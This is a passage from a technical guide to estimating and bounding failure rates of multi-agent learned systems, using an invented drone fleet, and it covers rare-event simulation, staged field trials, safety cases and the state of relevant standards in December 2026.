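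(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

The standard protocol for comparing training methods ends with 320 test episodes. If each episode lasts an hour and none has a near miss, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.93%, or about nine near misses per 1,000 hours. The drone claim allows less than one, so this result can't rule out a near-miss rate nine times what the claim permits. Supporting the claim takes about 3,000 hours without a near miss.

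Establishing a limit of one near miss per million hours would require about 3 million hours without a near miss, or 342 years of continuous flying in one sector. A fast simulator could simulate that many hours in about two days on 1,000 processor cores, if each simulated hour takes one minute on one core, but the limit would apply to the simulator and not to the city.

Requiring a clean test also fails many good fleets. If the true rate is 0.4 near misses per 1,000 hours, well inside the claim, the fleet has only a 30% chance of flying 3,000 hours without one. The evaluator can allow some near misses in exchange for a longer test:

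| Near misses allowed | Hours of testing needed | Chance that a fleet with a true rate of 0.4 per 1,000 hours passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,996 | 30% |
| 1 | 4,744 | 43% |
| 3 | 7,754 | 62% |
| 10 | 16,962 | 92% |

In every row, a fleet exactly at the limit of one per 1,000 hours has a 5% chance of passing.

### When the test contains failures

If the evaluator runs 10,000 episodes and three contain a near miss, the estimated near-miss rate is 0.03%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.006% to 0.088%. If the true rate were at the lower end, only 2.5% of such 10,000-episode tests would produce three or more near misses, and three or fewer would be equally rare if it were at the upper end.

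The familiar shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.004% to 0.064%. The lower limit is impossible and the upper limit is too low. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock use that kind of approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures.

The drone claim concerns only the upper limit, so the evaluator can assign the whole 5% error probability to that side. Three near misses in 10,000 hours then give an upper bound of 0.78 per 1,000 hours, and the fleet passes.

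### Ten drones are not ten independent tests

Suppose ten drones fly for 320 hours, a total of 3,200 drone-hours, and none is lost. An evaluator who treats the drone-hours as independent will calculate an upper bound on the loss rate of 0.094% per drone-hour. But if one fault, such as interference across the sector, can bring down all ten drones, each hour of flight counts as a single test, and the bound rises to 0.93%. Over 1,000 hours of fleet operation, the first bound allows for about nine lost drones and the second for 93.

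Most systems fall between these extremes. Survey statisticians use an approximation called the effective sample size:

effective drone-hours = 3,200 / (1 + 9ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two drones' failures in the same hour. It ranges from 0, when the failures are unrelated, to 1, when the drones always fail together. The 9 is the number of other drones.

| Correlation ρ | Effective drone-hours | Upper bound per drone-hour |
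| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,200 | 0.094% |
| 0.1 | 1,684 | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | 582 | 0.51% |
| 1 | 320 | 0.93% |

An evaluator can't estimate ρ from a test with no failures, because such a test doesn't show whether failures occur in groups. The estimate has to come from fault records or from tests that deliberately cause faults. Without such evidence, the safe assumption is that ρ = 1. The drone claim avoids much of this problem by counting near misses per hour of fleet operation.

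Outcomes in different hours can also depend on each other. If the 320 hours come from 40 days of flying, and the conditions that cause failures last all day, there may be only 40 independent tests. With 40 tests, the bound rises to 7.2%.

When there are failures, a clustered interval accounts for their grouping. Suppose the fleet has 30 near misses in 10,000 real hours, spread over 1,250 days. If the near misses are independent, the 95% interval is 2.0 to 4.3 per 1,000 hours. If instead all 30 happened on six windy days, five on each, the evaluator has only six independent events, and the exact 95% interval for the expected number of such days is 2.2 to 13.1. Multiplying by five near misses per day and dividing by 10,000 hours gives 1.1 to 6.5 near misses per 1,000 hours. If the number of near misses varies between days, the evaluator can use a bootstrap that resamples whole days, although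 six bad days are too few for it to work well.

Evaluators also need to count events consistently when two members of one fleet can collide. The self-driving car company Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. They have one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In the US in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. If the drone company counts each near miss once, while a rival counts every drone involved, and both divide by drone-hours, the company could look twice as safe with the same record.

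### Why plain simulation runs out

An upper bound is enough to accept or reject the claim, but the company may want the rate itself, for instance to compare two safety filters. With n independent runs and a small failure probability p, the typical relative error is about

1 / √(n × p)

Estimating a failure rate with an error of 10% takes about 100 failures. If a system fails once per million runs, that means 100 million runs. For a robot policy that failed about once in 2,800 runs, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) calculates that 100 failures would take about 280,000 runs.

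Large numbers of runs are feasible when the simulation is simple. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) reports roughly 800 million simulations of a car meeting another vehicle at an intersection, which took three weeks and produced 5,020 failures across four scenarios. Ten drones with neural networks, radio links and gusts would take far longer to simulate, and their failure rates may be lower. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the chance of a road crash in any one time step between one in a billion and one in a million. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), estimating a near mid-air collision probability of one in a billion would require billions of simulated encounters.

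### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let p(x) be the natural probability of a scenario x, and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate over N runs is

(1/N) × sum of W(xᵢ) × F(xᵢ), where W(x) = p(x) / q(x)

F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose two of the invented drones meet, and they can have a near miss only if a radio has failed and a strong gust hits. The radio fails in one encounter in 1,000 and a gust hits in one in 100, independently. When both happen, 40% of encounters end in a near miss. The evaluator makes each condition occur in half of the test runs:

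| Conditions | Natural probability | Probability in the test | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| radio failed, strong gust | 0.00001 | 0.25 | 0.00004 |
| radio failed, no gust | 0.00099 | 0.25 | 0.00396 |
| radio working, strong gust | 0.00999 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| radio working, no gust | 0.98901 | 0.25 | 3.96 |

In 1,000 runs, about 250 combine a failed radio with a gust, and about 100 of those end in a near miss. The estimate is

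100 × 0.00004 / 1,000 = 0.000004

or four near misses per million encounters, which is correct. The relative error is about 10%. Plain simulation would need about 25 million runs to do as well.

Lee and colleagues' adaptive stress testing also favours dangerous disturbances, but it looks for the likeliest failure and doesn't estimate a rate.

The method underestimates the failure rate when the test conditions leave out a type of failure. Suppose the two drones load different maps once in every 50,000 encounters, and this always causes a near miss. That adds 20 near misses per million encounters, which raises the true rate from four per million to 24. If the evaluator never tests mismatched maps, the estimate stays at four per million. More runs only narrow the interval around it, making the evaluator more certain of a figure that is one-sixth of the true rate.

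Leaving mismatched maps at their natural frequency makes the estimator correct on average, but nearly every individual estimate is still badly wrong. The fault has a 2% chance of appearing in 1,000 runs, so the estimate will usually still be about four per million. If the fault does appear in a run with a working radio and no gust, that one run has a weight of 3.96 and raises the estimate to about 4,000 per million.

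*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reproduced this problem in a simple model with three separate regions of failure. A method that concentrated its runs too tightly missed the third region and gave a biased estimate. Spreading the runs more widely, with a heavy-tailed distribution, helped to find it. The robot study mixes in some runs that keep every scenario possible. Both precautions are sensible, but neither guarantees that a limited number of runs will include a very rare type of failure.

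The evaluator also has to choose q. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* describes the cross-entropy method, which does this in rounds. In each round, a common version runs the simulation, keeps the runs that came closest to failure, and adjusts q to make similar conditions more likely. If the early rounds find only one type of failure, the later ones will concentrate on it.

Long episodes with many agents cause another difficulty. If the test changes the probabilities at every step, a run's weight is the product of its steps' weights. In an hour-long run with 3,600 one-second steps, if each step's weight typically differs from 1 by 10%, the run's weight can easily be 400 times larger or smaller than usual, so a handful of runs dominates the estimate. The evaluator can reduce the problem by changing the probabilities only in the few seconds before drones meet.

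Ordinary exact intervals don't apply to weighted results. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error guarantee for a limited number of weighted runs. Such a guarantee still depends on p, so it can't correct a wrong estimate of how often radios fail.

A policy's own randomness can cause failures too. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, alter a model's weights so that it takes rare actions more often, then correct the probability estimate for the change. They tested this on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they had independent reference probabilities. A similar approach might suit drones whose policies choose actions at random, but it would not make wind or radio faults more common.

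### An application with interacting traffic

The best recent example with many interacting vehicles is *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Michigan. The team tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe on a simulated copy of the university's test track, which has six intersections with traffic lights and three roundabouts. They built simulated traffic from recordings of human drivers, then trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres more often and used importance sampling to correct for this.

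Running about 3,500 laps took 936 hours and gave an estimated 0.00301 crashes per mile, or one per 332 miles. This is about 1,000 times the average rate for human drivers. The traffic also exposed a bug that a fixed list of scenarios could easily have missed. The software replanned its path and got stuck if another vehicle entered a small roundabout at a particular relative position.

Liu and colleagues first checked the simulated traffic without the added danger. It had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records, and the mix of crash types was also close to local records. But this match can't show how human drivers would respond to the software, which doesn't drive like a person.

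The study is not a demanding test of the method's efficiency, because Autoware crashed so often. Plain simulation would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The study also tested only one vehicle. For the drone fleet, the evaluator would have to make dangerous encounters more likely for ten learned agents that affect one another.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Splitting, also called subset simulation, leaves the natural probabilities alone. It divides the path to a failure into stages that are each fairly common, then multiplies the probabilities:

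P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2 | stage 1) × … × P(failure | last stage)

For two drones, the stages could be decreasing distances between them. If one run in ten reaches each new stage from the one before, six stages give an estimated failure probability of one in a million.

Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024), in *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, apply this to two self-driving cars that try to move into the same middle lane at the same moment, each with a human driver behind it. One car can detect the other's intention and decide whether to carry on or turn back. The algorithm works like this:

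1. It runs a fixed number of simulations, say 1,000, until each reaches the next stage or runs out of time.
2. It records the share that got there. If 130 did, this stage's probability is 13%.
3. It discards the other 870 and copies the 130 until there are 1,000 again. Each gets seven copies, and 90 of them, picked at random, get one more.
4. It continues all 1,000 from where they were, with new random disturbances.

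If a run has a 10% chance of passing each of six stages, estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% would take about 5,400 independent runs per stage. That is 32,400 partial runs, compared with 100 million full runs without the stages. The real error is larger because the runs are not independent, as many of them branch from the same few earlier runs.

Splitting also works outside transport. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) uses it to estimate how often a power grid loses stability. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines stages with importance sampling and reports accurate estimates for probabilities between one in 100 and one in 100,000.

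Splitting, like importance sampling, can miss a type of failure. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) explains that when failures have several separate causes, the runs can get trapped near one of them, making the estimate inaccurate. The paper proposes choosing stages that preserve runs in several directions.

Someone evaluating drones might define the stages by the distance between the closest pair. This could discard runs that are heading toward a three-drone failure while every pair is still far apart. If no run reaches the next stage, the estimate is zero whether or not the system is safe. The evaluator should repeat the procedure with different seeds and different definitions of the stages. For two or three drones, the evaluator can also compare the result with a very large simulation that doesn't use stages.

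### How to get a false bound from correct arithmetic

A 95% bound assumes that the evaluator fixed the policy and the test in advance. Suppose the company saves 20 versions of its policy during training, and each averages one near miss per 1,000 hours. It tests each for 2,996 hours and keeps one that had no near misses. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean test, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will have a clean test. The company should retest the version it picks on new episodes. Alternatively, it could require 5,992 clean hours from each version, which keeps the chance that any of them falsely passes at no more than 5%.

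Stopping when the results look good has a similar effect. If the company restarts the clock after every near miss and keeps flying until it has 2,996 clean hours in a row, the same unacceptable fleet will always pass eventually, after about 19,000 hours on average. Switching rows in the table of allowed near misses is a less obvious way of doing this. If the company aims for no near misses, then accepts one by 4,744 hours, then three by 7,754, the chance of a false pass doubles from 5% to 10%.

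After a policy is repaired, the test that found its failures also can't be reused to bound its failure rate. Suppose the fleet has ten near misses in 10,000 simulated hours. The company retrains the policy on those ten and reruns the same 10,000 hours with no near misses. The formula gives a bound of 0.3 per 1,000 hours. But a policy that had only memorised how to avoid those ten situations would get the same result, and it could still have one near miss per 1,000 new hours. The rerun can check whether the repair worked, but the bound has to come from new hours.

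More testing can't correct for an unrealistic mix of scenarios. In the earlier example, strong wind and a failed radio coincided in 0.5% of hours, and the fleet had about 0.4 near misses per 1,000 hours overall. If the two actually coincide in 3% of hours, the overall rate is about 1.4 and the fleet doesn't meet its claim. An evaluator who uses the 0.5% figure could wrongly conclude that the fleet passes, even after simulating a billion hours.

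Scenarios chosen for their difficulty are even less suitable for estimating failure rates. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, Autoware failed 224 of 723 cases, or 31%. The test helps developers find weaknesses, but its failure rate depends on how many hard cases the team included. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator they used, makes the same point about crash rates from predefined scenarios.

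### From RAND's calculation to Waymo's mileage

Kalra and Paddock applied the formula for tests without failures to self-driving cars. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

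They concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, although a few million miles could be enough for more common outcomes if the cars drove perfectly. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) added that such comparisons with human drivers hold only if the cars are driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions". For example, a million miles driven in sunny weather in Phoenix are weak evidence of how safely a car drives in snow.

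Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. This almost equals RAND's lower figure of 275 million miles, but it isn't enough to answer RAND's question, because those miles have to be free of deaths and Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo's miles also come from more than one software release, so only some of them are direct evidence about the current one.

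For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the evidence is much stronger than RAND's totals might suggest. Waymo reports 55 fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes where 58 were expected. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of three is 0.6 to 8.8, so chance alone is a very unlikely explanation. A difference that large can be detected without billions of miles of driving. Waymo adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day.

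An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two percentages aren't directly comparable because they cover different miles and crashes of different severity.

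All the driverless miles came from cars already on public roads, so they couldn't have justified the first driverless trip. The drone company faces the same problem, because it can collect 3,000 real hours in a supervised trial but not 3 million.

### Can testing alone show a very low rate?

The case against relying on tests alone is strongest for very low rates. Suppose the evaluator starts with no idea of the fleet's near-miss rate and treats all values as equally likely. After n clean hours, the probability that the next t hours are also clean is

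n / (n + t)

After 3,000 hours without a near miss, the chance of one in the next 3,000 hours is even. The fleet would fly those hours in about eight months at 12 hours a day. The chance of ten years without a near miss is about 6%. A test can therefore support confidence over a period about as long as the test, but not over one many times longer.

Simulation doesn't remove this limit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a failure that happens once in 10,000 real hours. That possibility alone adds one failure per million hours to the expected failure rate, and running the same simulator for longer won't reduce it.

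Bayesians reply that evaluators usually have some evidence before a new test, such as a proof about the safety filter, a service record from a similar policy, or results from earlier tests. They express how much confidence that evidence justifies as a prior probability, then update it with the new results.

In a simple version, the evaluator believes with probability θ that the fleet's rate is a tenth of the limit. Otherwise, the rate is exactly at the limit, which is the unacceptable rate that is hardest to detect. If L is the limit, the probability that the fleet is unacceptable after n clean hours is

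(1 − θ)e^(−Ln) / [(1 − θ)e^(−Ln) + θe^(−Ln/10)]

This is how many clean hours it takes to bring that probability down to 5%:

| Prior probability θ that the fleet is good | Limit of one per 1,000 hours | Limit of one per million hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3,270 | 3.27 million |
| 80% | 1,730 | 1.73 million |
| 90% | 830 | 830,000 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The reply is strong for the drone claim, because if the company can justify a prior of 90%, it needs less than a third of the 3,000 clean hours. But for a limit of one failure per million hours, the result depends almost entirely on the prior. Starting from 90%, 10,000 clean hours raise the probability that the fleet is good to just 90.1%, so anyone who doubted the prior should still doubt the result.

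The evaluator therefore has to justify the prior as carefully as the test. In the earlier invented comparison, 10 of method A's 12 training runs met the limit, with an average of 0.2 near misses per 1,000 hours. This could support a prior of about 80% for a new policy from that method, but not 99%, however confident the engineers are. Because 0.2 is twice the good rate used in the table, the company would need about 1,950 clean hours instead of 1,730, which is still roughly a third less than 3,000.

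Some priors also make the evidence irrelevant. If the evaluator gives zero probability to a fault that disables all ten drones at once, no test result can raise that probability. Even if all ten drones fell in the same second, the evaluator would have to attribute it to coincidence. The prior for a fleet should give shared faults a nonzero probability, even if nobody has seen one.

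## Field trials and the case for approval

The drone company needs real flight hours to support its claim, but it can't collect them until it has permission to fly. The usual solution is a staged release. Each stage puts a few more people at risk than the one before, and provides the evidence for deciding whether to start the next.

### From recommendations to a full fleet

Here is an invented plan for the ten drones:

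| Stage | What flies | Entry criterion | Stop criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Recommendations only | the old rule-based controller flies the drones, while the new policy receives the same live data and only recommends actions | simulated near-miss rate below the claim's limit, with 95% confidence | a recommendation arrives late or would steer a drone into a building |
| 2. Small fleet | two drones, then five, over a river, with a safety pilot for each | 200 hours of recommendations without a stop | any collision, or a near miss that the simulator can't reproduce |
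| 3. Full fleet with pilots | ten drones over the river for 100 hours, with a safety pilot for each | 100 hours at each smaller size without a stop | any collision, or a second near miss, counting those the pilots prevented |
| 4. Supervised service | ten drones over the eastern sector for 4,744 hours, with one supervisor | stage 3 completed | any collision, a second near miss, or flight outside the operating domain |
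| 5. Wider release | the same fleet in one more sector at a time | stage 4 completed | any collision, or more near misses than the claim makes plausible |

The company should set the stop criteria before the first flight, because after a near miss people can nearly always find a reason to call it a special case.

The first stage can expose missing data, slow software and absurd commands at no risk to anyone. But like the similar stage on Interstate 24, it can't show how traffic responds to the policy. The old controller is still flying the drones, and within seconds it may have put them in positions that the new policy would have avoided, or kept them out of trouble that the new policy would have caused.

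Safety pilots can hide failures by taking over before they happen. Suppose stage 3 ends after 100 hours with no near misses, but the pilots took over 12 times. The evaluator replays those 12 situations in the simulator without the takeovers, and two end in a near miss. That is a rate of 20 per 1,000 hours, and the next stage replaces ten pilots with one supervisor, so the fleet fails stage 3. This rule would rarely stop an acceptable fleet, since a fleet exactly at the claim's limit has only about a 1 in 200 chance of two or more near misses in 100 hours.

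Even a perfect stage 3 provides little evidence for the claim, because 100 hours without a near miss give an upper bound of 30 near misses per 1,000 hours. Only stage 4 is long enough to test the claim, and it takes 13 months at 12 hours a day.

Wider release also changes how much risk is acceptable. By the earlier estimate, a fleet that only just meets the claim would have about one collision every 11 years. Ten such fleets in ten sectors would together have nearly one a year. The company should therefore tighten the claim before it expands, even if the drones stay the same.

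### Why ordinary trials mislead when agents interact

Suppose the company wants to know whether a new policy reduces delays. In an ordinary randomised trial, five of the ten drones would get the new policy and five would keep the old one. Comparing the two groups works only if one drone's policy doesn't affect another drone's delays, but it does when the drones share airspace.

Say the new policy enters crossings without slowing down, while the old one gives way. These are invented average delays per delivery:

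| | Old policy | New policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five drones with each policy | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |
| All ten drones with the same policy | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |

Switching the whole fleet to the new policy adds 30 seconds, although the trial with mixed policies suggests that it saves 40. In the mixed fleet, the new drones gain time by delaying the old ones. When all ten drones carry the new policy, none gives way, and the safety filter has to stop both drones at most crossings.

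The error can also go the other way. If a few cars with learned controllers smooth out the traffic on a motorway, the ordinary cars behind them benefit too, so comparing the two groups will understate the improvement.

Comparing the safety of old and new drones is also difficult because a near miss between one of each belongs to both groups. Assigning blame for the near miss doesn't show what would happen if all the drones were new.

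### Assigning whole sectors or days

The solution is to run the same policy on all drones that can interact with each other. The company can do this by randomly assigning policies to whole sectors, or to whole days if it has only one sector.

Suppose the company picks six pairs of days, matching the days in each pair by weekday and forecast wind. A coin toss decides which day of each pair gets the new policy. The drones land every night, so no traffic carries over. These are the invented results:

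| Pair | Delay with old policy (s) | Delay with new policy (s) | Difference (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58 | 86 | 28 |
| 2 | 63 | 91 | 28 |
| 3 | 55 | 88 | 33 |
| 4 | 70 | 95 | 25 |
| 5 | 61 | 94 | 33 |
| 6 | 59 | 89 | 30 |
| Average | 61 | 90.5 | 29.5 |

The six coin tosses could have come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If the policy made no difference, each day's delay would have been the same whatever the coin showed, and only two of the 64 ways would give an average gap this large in either direction. The probability of such a result by luck is therefore 2/64, or about 3%.

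The main drawback of this design is that the sample is 12 days, however many thousand parcels the drones delivered. This also rules out some shortcuts, such as comparing just two sectors, one for each policy, because the company could never separate the effect of the policy from the difference between the sectors.

Other operators may take weeks to adapt to a new policy, so a trial that switches policies every day won't measure the effect of that adaptation. A trial that assigns policies by sector can keep each one in place for months, but drones and rerouted traffic cross the borders between sectors, so the evaluator should exclude a strip along each border from the results. A company that plans to expand anyway can introduce the new policy to its sectors in a random order, which turns the release into a trial.

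This trial runs for 12 hours a day over 12 days, a total of 144 hours. That is long enough to compare filter interventions, delays and moderately close passes, but too short to compare near misses that occur once per 1,000 hours.

### The US Air Force trial of December 2026

One of the most ambitious recent trials with several autonomous vehicles involves the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. In early December 2026, two YFQ-42s, made by General Atomics, and two YFQ-44s, made by Anduril, flew about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for an exercise called Emerald Flag, according to Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*. These aircraft had not joined crewed fighters in a large exercise before. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest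 Test Yet* describes the exercise as their largest evaluation to date.

The programme has moved in stages. The weapons tests began with aircraft carrying inert missiles. An Anduril aircraft then fired a live missile in July, and a General Atomics aircraft did the same in November, both at digital targets over the Mojave Desert, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). Separately, the Hivemind software flew the aircraft in formation and performed air combat tactics, as Stassis reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (2026).

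The public record includes the types and number of uncrewed aircraft, the bases, the order of earlier tests and the general purpose. An officer in the unit preparing the aircraft for service said in September that their part would be small, and that building trust would matter as much as checking whether the radio works. Trevithick and Altman add that Emerald Flag usually focuses on networks and command links, which any such team depends on.

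These accounts omit much of what an evaluator would need, including entry and stop criteria, flight hours, close approaches, and the number of times a human took over. They also don't describe how the developers produced the software that flies the aircraft, so it may not involve agents that learned together. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it would not comment on test plans or desired outcomes beforehand and would release only "limited details" afterwards.

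Outsiders can't cite the exercise as evidence that MARL is safe, although the Air Force has obvious reasons for secrecy and may have excellent evidence it hasn't shared. The exercise also involved only four aircraft, while the Air Force plans to have at least 500 by 2032, so even a flawless result would leave larger groups untested.

### What a safety case adds

A list of passed tests doesn't explain why the tests are enough. A safety case does. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and it allows a reviewer to challenge each step. Here is a short one for the invented fleet, with invented results:

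The company claims that ten drones with policy version 12, their radio links, their collision-avoidance filter and one supervisor have less than one near mid-air collision per 1,000 hours of fleet operation in the eastern sector, within the stated limits on wind, traffic and radio faults. The drones detect when they are about to leave those limits, and land. Within the limits, both simulation and supervised service support the claimed rate. Three near misses in 10,000 simulated hours, with conditions in their natural proportions, give an upper bound of 0.78 per 1,000 hours, and supervised service produced one near miss in 4,744 hours. The tests included unfamiliar aircraft and likely faults. The company also searched for failures and repaired all those it found, and the search caught 18 of 20 planted defects. Ground radar measures near misses independently, so the company will notice if the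 claim stops being true. The strongest objection is that the policy and the filter both rely on the drones' reported positions. Interference with satellite signals could mislead both, in all ten drones at once, and the company has no real flights that show what would happen.

The objection is serious. In the earlier example, interference hit the whole sector once in 10,000 hours. If each such event caused ten near misses, those near misses alone would reach the claim's limit of one per 1,000 hours. There is a 62% chance that no such event would occur in 4,744 hours of supervised service, and the simulation includes one only if somebody programmed it.

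The company could respond with a dedicated test in which it cuts all ten position signals over a closed range, in realistic traffic patterns, and the fleet has to land. After 59 landings without a near miss, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a near miss is 5% per signal loss. If interference cuts the signals once per 10,000 hours, and at most 5% of those losses cause ten near misses each, the rate is no more than 0.05 near misses per 1,000 hours. This answers the objection if interference is that rare and the range resembles the city. Otherwise, the company needs a second source of position data.

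Formal verification can support part of the argument. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints* (Riley, 2022) starts with a simplified model of the task. Software checks which high-level plans meet the safety requirements in that model, and the agents then learn only within an approved plan. For the drones, such a plan might allow only one drone at a time between two towers. As with any model checking, the guarantee covers only the model, and Riley evaluated the method in simulated navigation tasks, several with only two or three agents.

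Critics of safety cases worry that a company arguing that its system is safe will find reasons to believe it. The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which killed 14 people, is a strong example. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the team behind the aircraft's safety case had already assumed it was safe and missed serious hazards. The best protection is a reviewer who doesn't work for the project, has access to the raw results and has to write the strongest objection to the safety case.

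### Standards and law in December 2026

No standard or law in the following table sets out a specific way to test several learned agents that affect one another.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Several interacting learned agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UL 4600, for autonomous products | voluntary standard; third edition, 2023 | the safety case has to consider interactions, but there is no dedicated method for agents that learned together |
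| ISO 21448, for road vehicles | voluntary standard, 2022 | no; other road users are part of one vehicle's surroundings |
| ISO/PAS 8800, for AI in road vehicles | voluntary specification, 2024 | no; it concerns AI components within a vehicle |
| AMLAS, from the University of York | free guidance, 2021 | no; it builds the argument for one learned component |
| EASA's machine-learning guidance, Issue 02 | non-binding guidance | no; it does not extend to reinforcement learning |
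| EASA's Proposed Issue 03 | draft, June 2026 | it adds reinforcement learning as a technique |
| EASA's first proposed AI rules | proposal, not in force | no; they leave reinforcement learning for later |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | adopted, but not yet applicable | only in general terms |

UL 4600 is closest to what the drone company needs, because it requires a safety case and lists topics the case must cover. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't see in low sun. That idea fits learned policies well, since two drones can collide while every part of both is working. Both ISO documents are for road vehicles, so the company could adapt ideas from them but not apply them directly.

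AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) has six stages, from defining the component's safety role to deploying it, and explains what evidence each stage should produce. It was designed for supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples. A 2025 adaptation, AMLAS-RL, covers reinforcement learning, but its worked example involves only one wheeled vehicle.

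EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, is further along than most regulators but has no binding AI rules yet. Issue 02 of its AI guidance covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and "Level 3" systems, EASA's category for advanced automation, according to the agency's announcement. A fleet that avoids aircraft by itself while one person watches ten drones would probably be Level 3.

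EASA is developing the binding rules separately. It published its first proposal in November 2025 and was still preparing responses to the comments in September 2026, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). That proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. A second proposal is meant to apply the framework to particular kinds of aviation.

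High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include AI safety components in critical infrastructure such as transport, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A learned controller for road traffic or a power grid could qualify. Its provider would have to manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system is accurate and robust. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from interaction with people or other systems. That requirement could cover ten drones meeting a rival's fleet, but it doesn't explicitly require a test of that situation.

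The duties are not yet in effect. The EU Council gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Under the timetable it negotiated with the Parliament, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some new rules apply from 2 December 2026 (THEMIS 5.0, *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again*, 2026), but the new prohibition the Commission lists for that month concerns AI-generated sexual material, not safety-critical systems.

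The Act leaves aircraft, including drones, to aviation law, but aviation rules must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA describes its first proposal as a response to those requirements. Until such rules are in place, the drone company needs the same operating approval as any other drone operator, and a regulator can make multi-agent tests a condition of that approval.

### A one-page reporting sheet

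A reader should be able to find the main facts on one page, whatever the regulator asks for. In the next table, the middle column lists what to report, and the last column gives the corresponding details for *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026), a paper on keeping aircraft apart.

Aziz and Wei trained a policy that tells simulated air taxis to speed up, slow down or hold their speed. Its network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, which can handle any number of nearby aircraft. They compared networks with one, two and three layers and recommend the single-layer network. The paper is about which network generalises best, and nobody has proposed certifying an aircraft based on it. A company would have to fill the paper's gaps before using the policy in service.

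| Item | What to report | Aziz and Wei |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | safety event, tolerated rate, confidence and everything under test | near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft within 500 feet. **Gap:** tolerated rate, confidence, backup collision-avoidance system |
| Domain | fleet size, weather, traffic and permitted faults | 1–20 aircraft, or 1–10 on random routes, in a sector with a radius of about 30 nautical miles. **Gap:** weather limits |
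| Scenarios | number, source and what training left out | 1,000 episodes; three route layouts absent from training, plus the training layout |
| Unfamiliar agents | partners, episodes with each and the worst result | **Gap:** none reported |
| Disturbances | type, strength, duration and number of agents affected | **Gap:** none reported; communications are error-free |
| Search effort | method, computing budget and planted defects found | **Gap:** no search for failures reported |
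| Training runs | number started, spread of results and how the team chose one | three for each network depth. **Gap:** safety results for each run |
| Failure bound | events, hours and upper bound for the frozen policy | average of 0.002 near mid-air collisions per episode. **Gap:** hours and upper bound |
| Simulator evidence | comparison with real operations | BlueSky, an air traffic simulator. **Gap:** comparison with flights |
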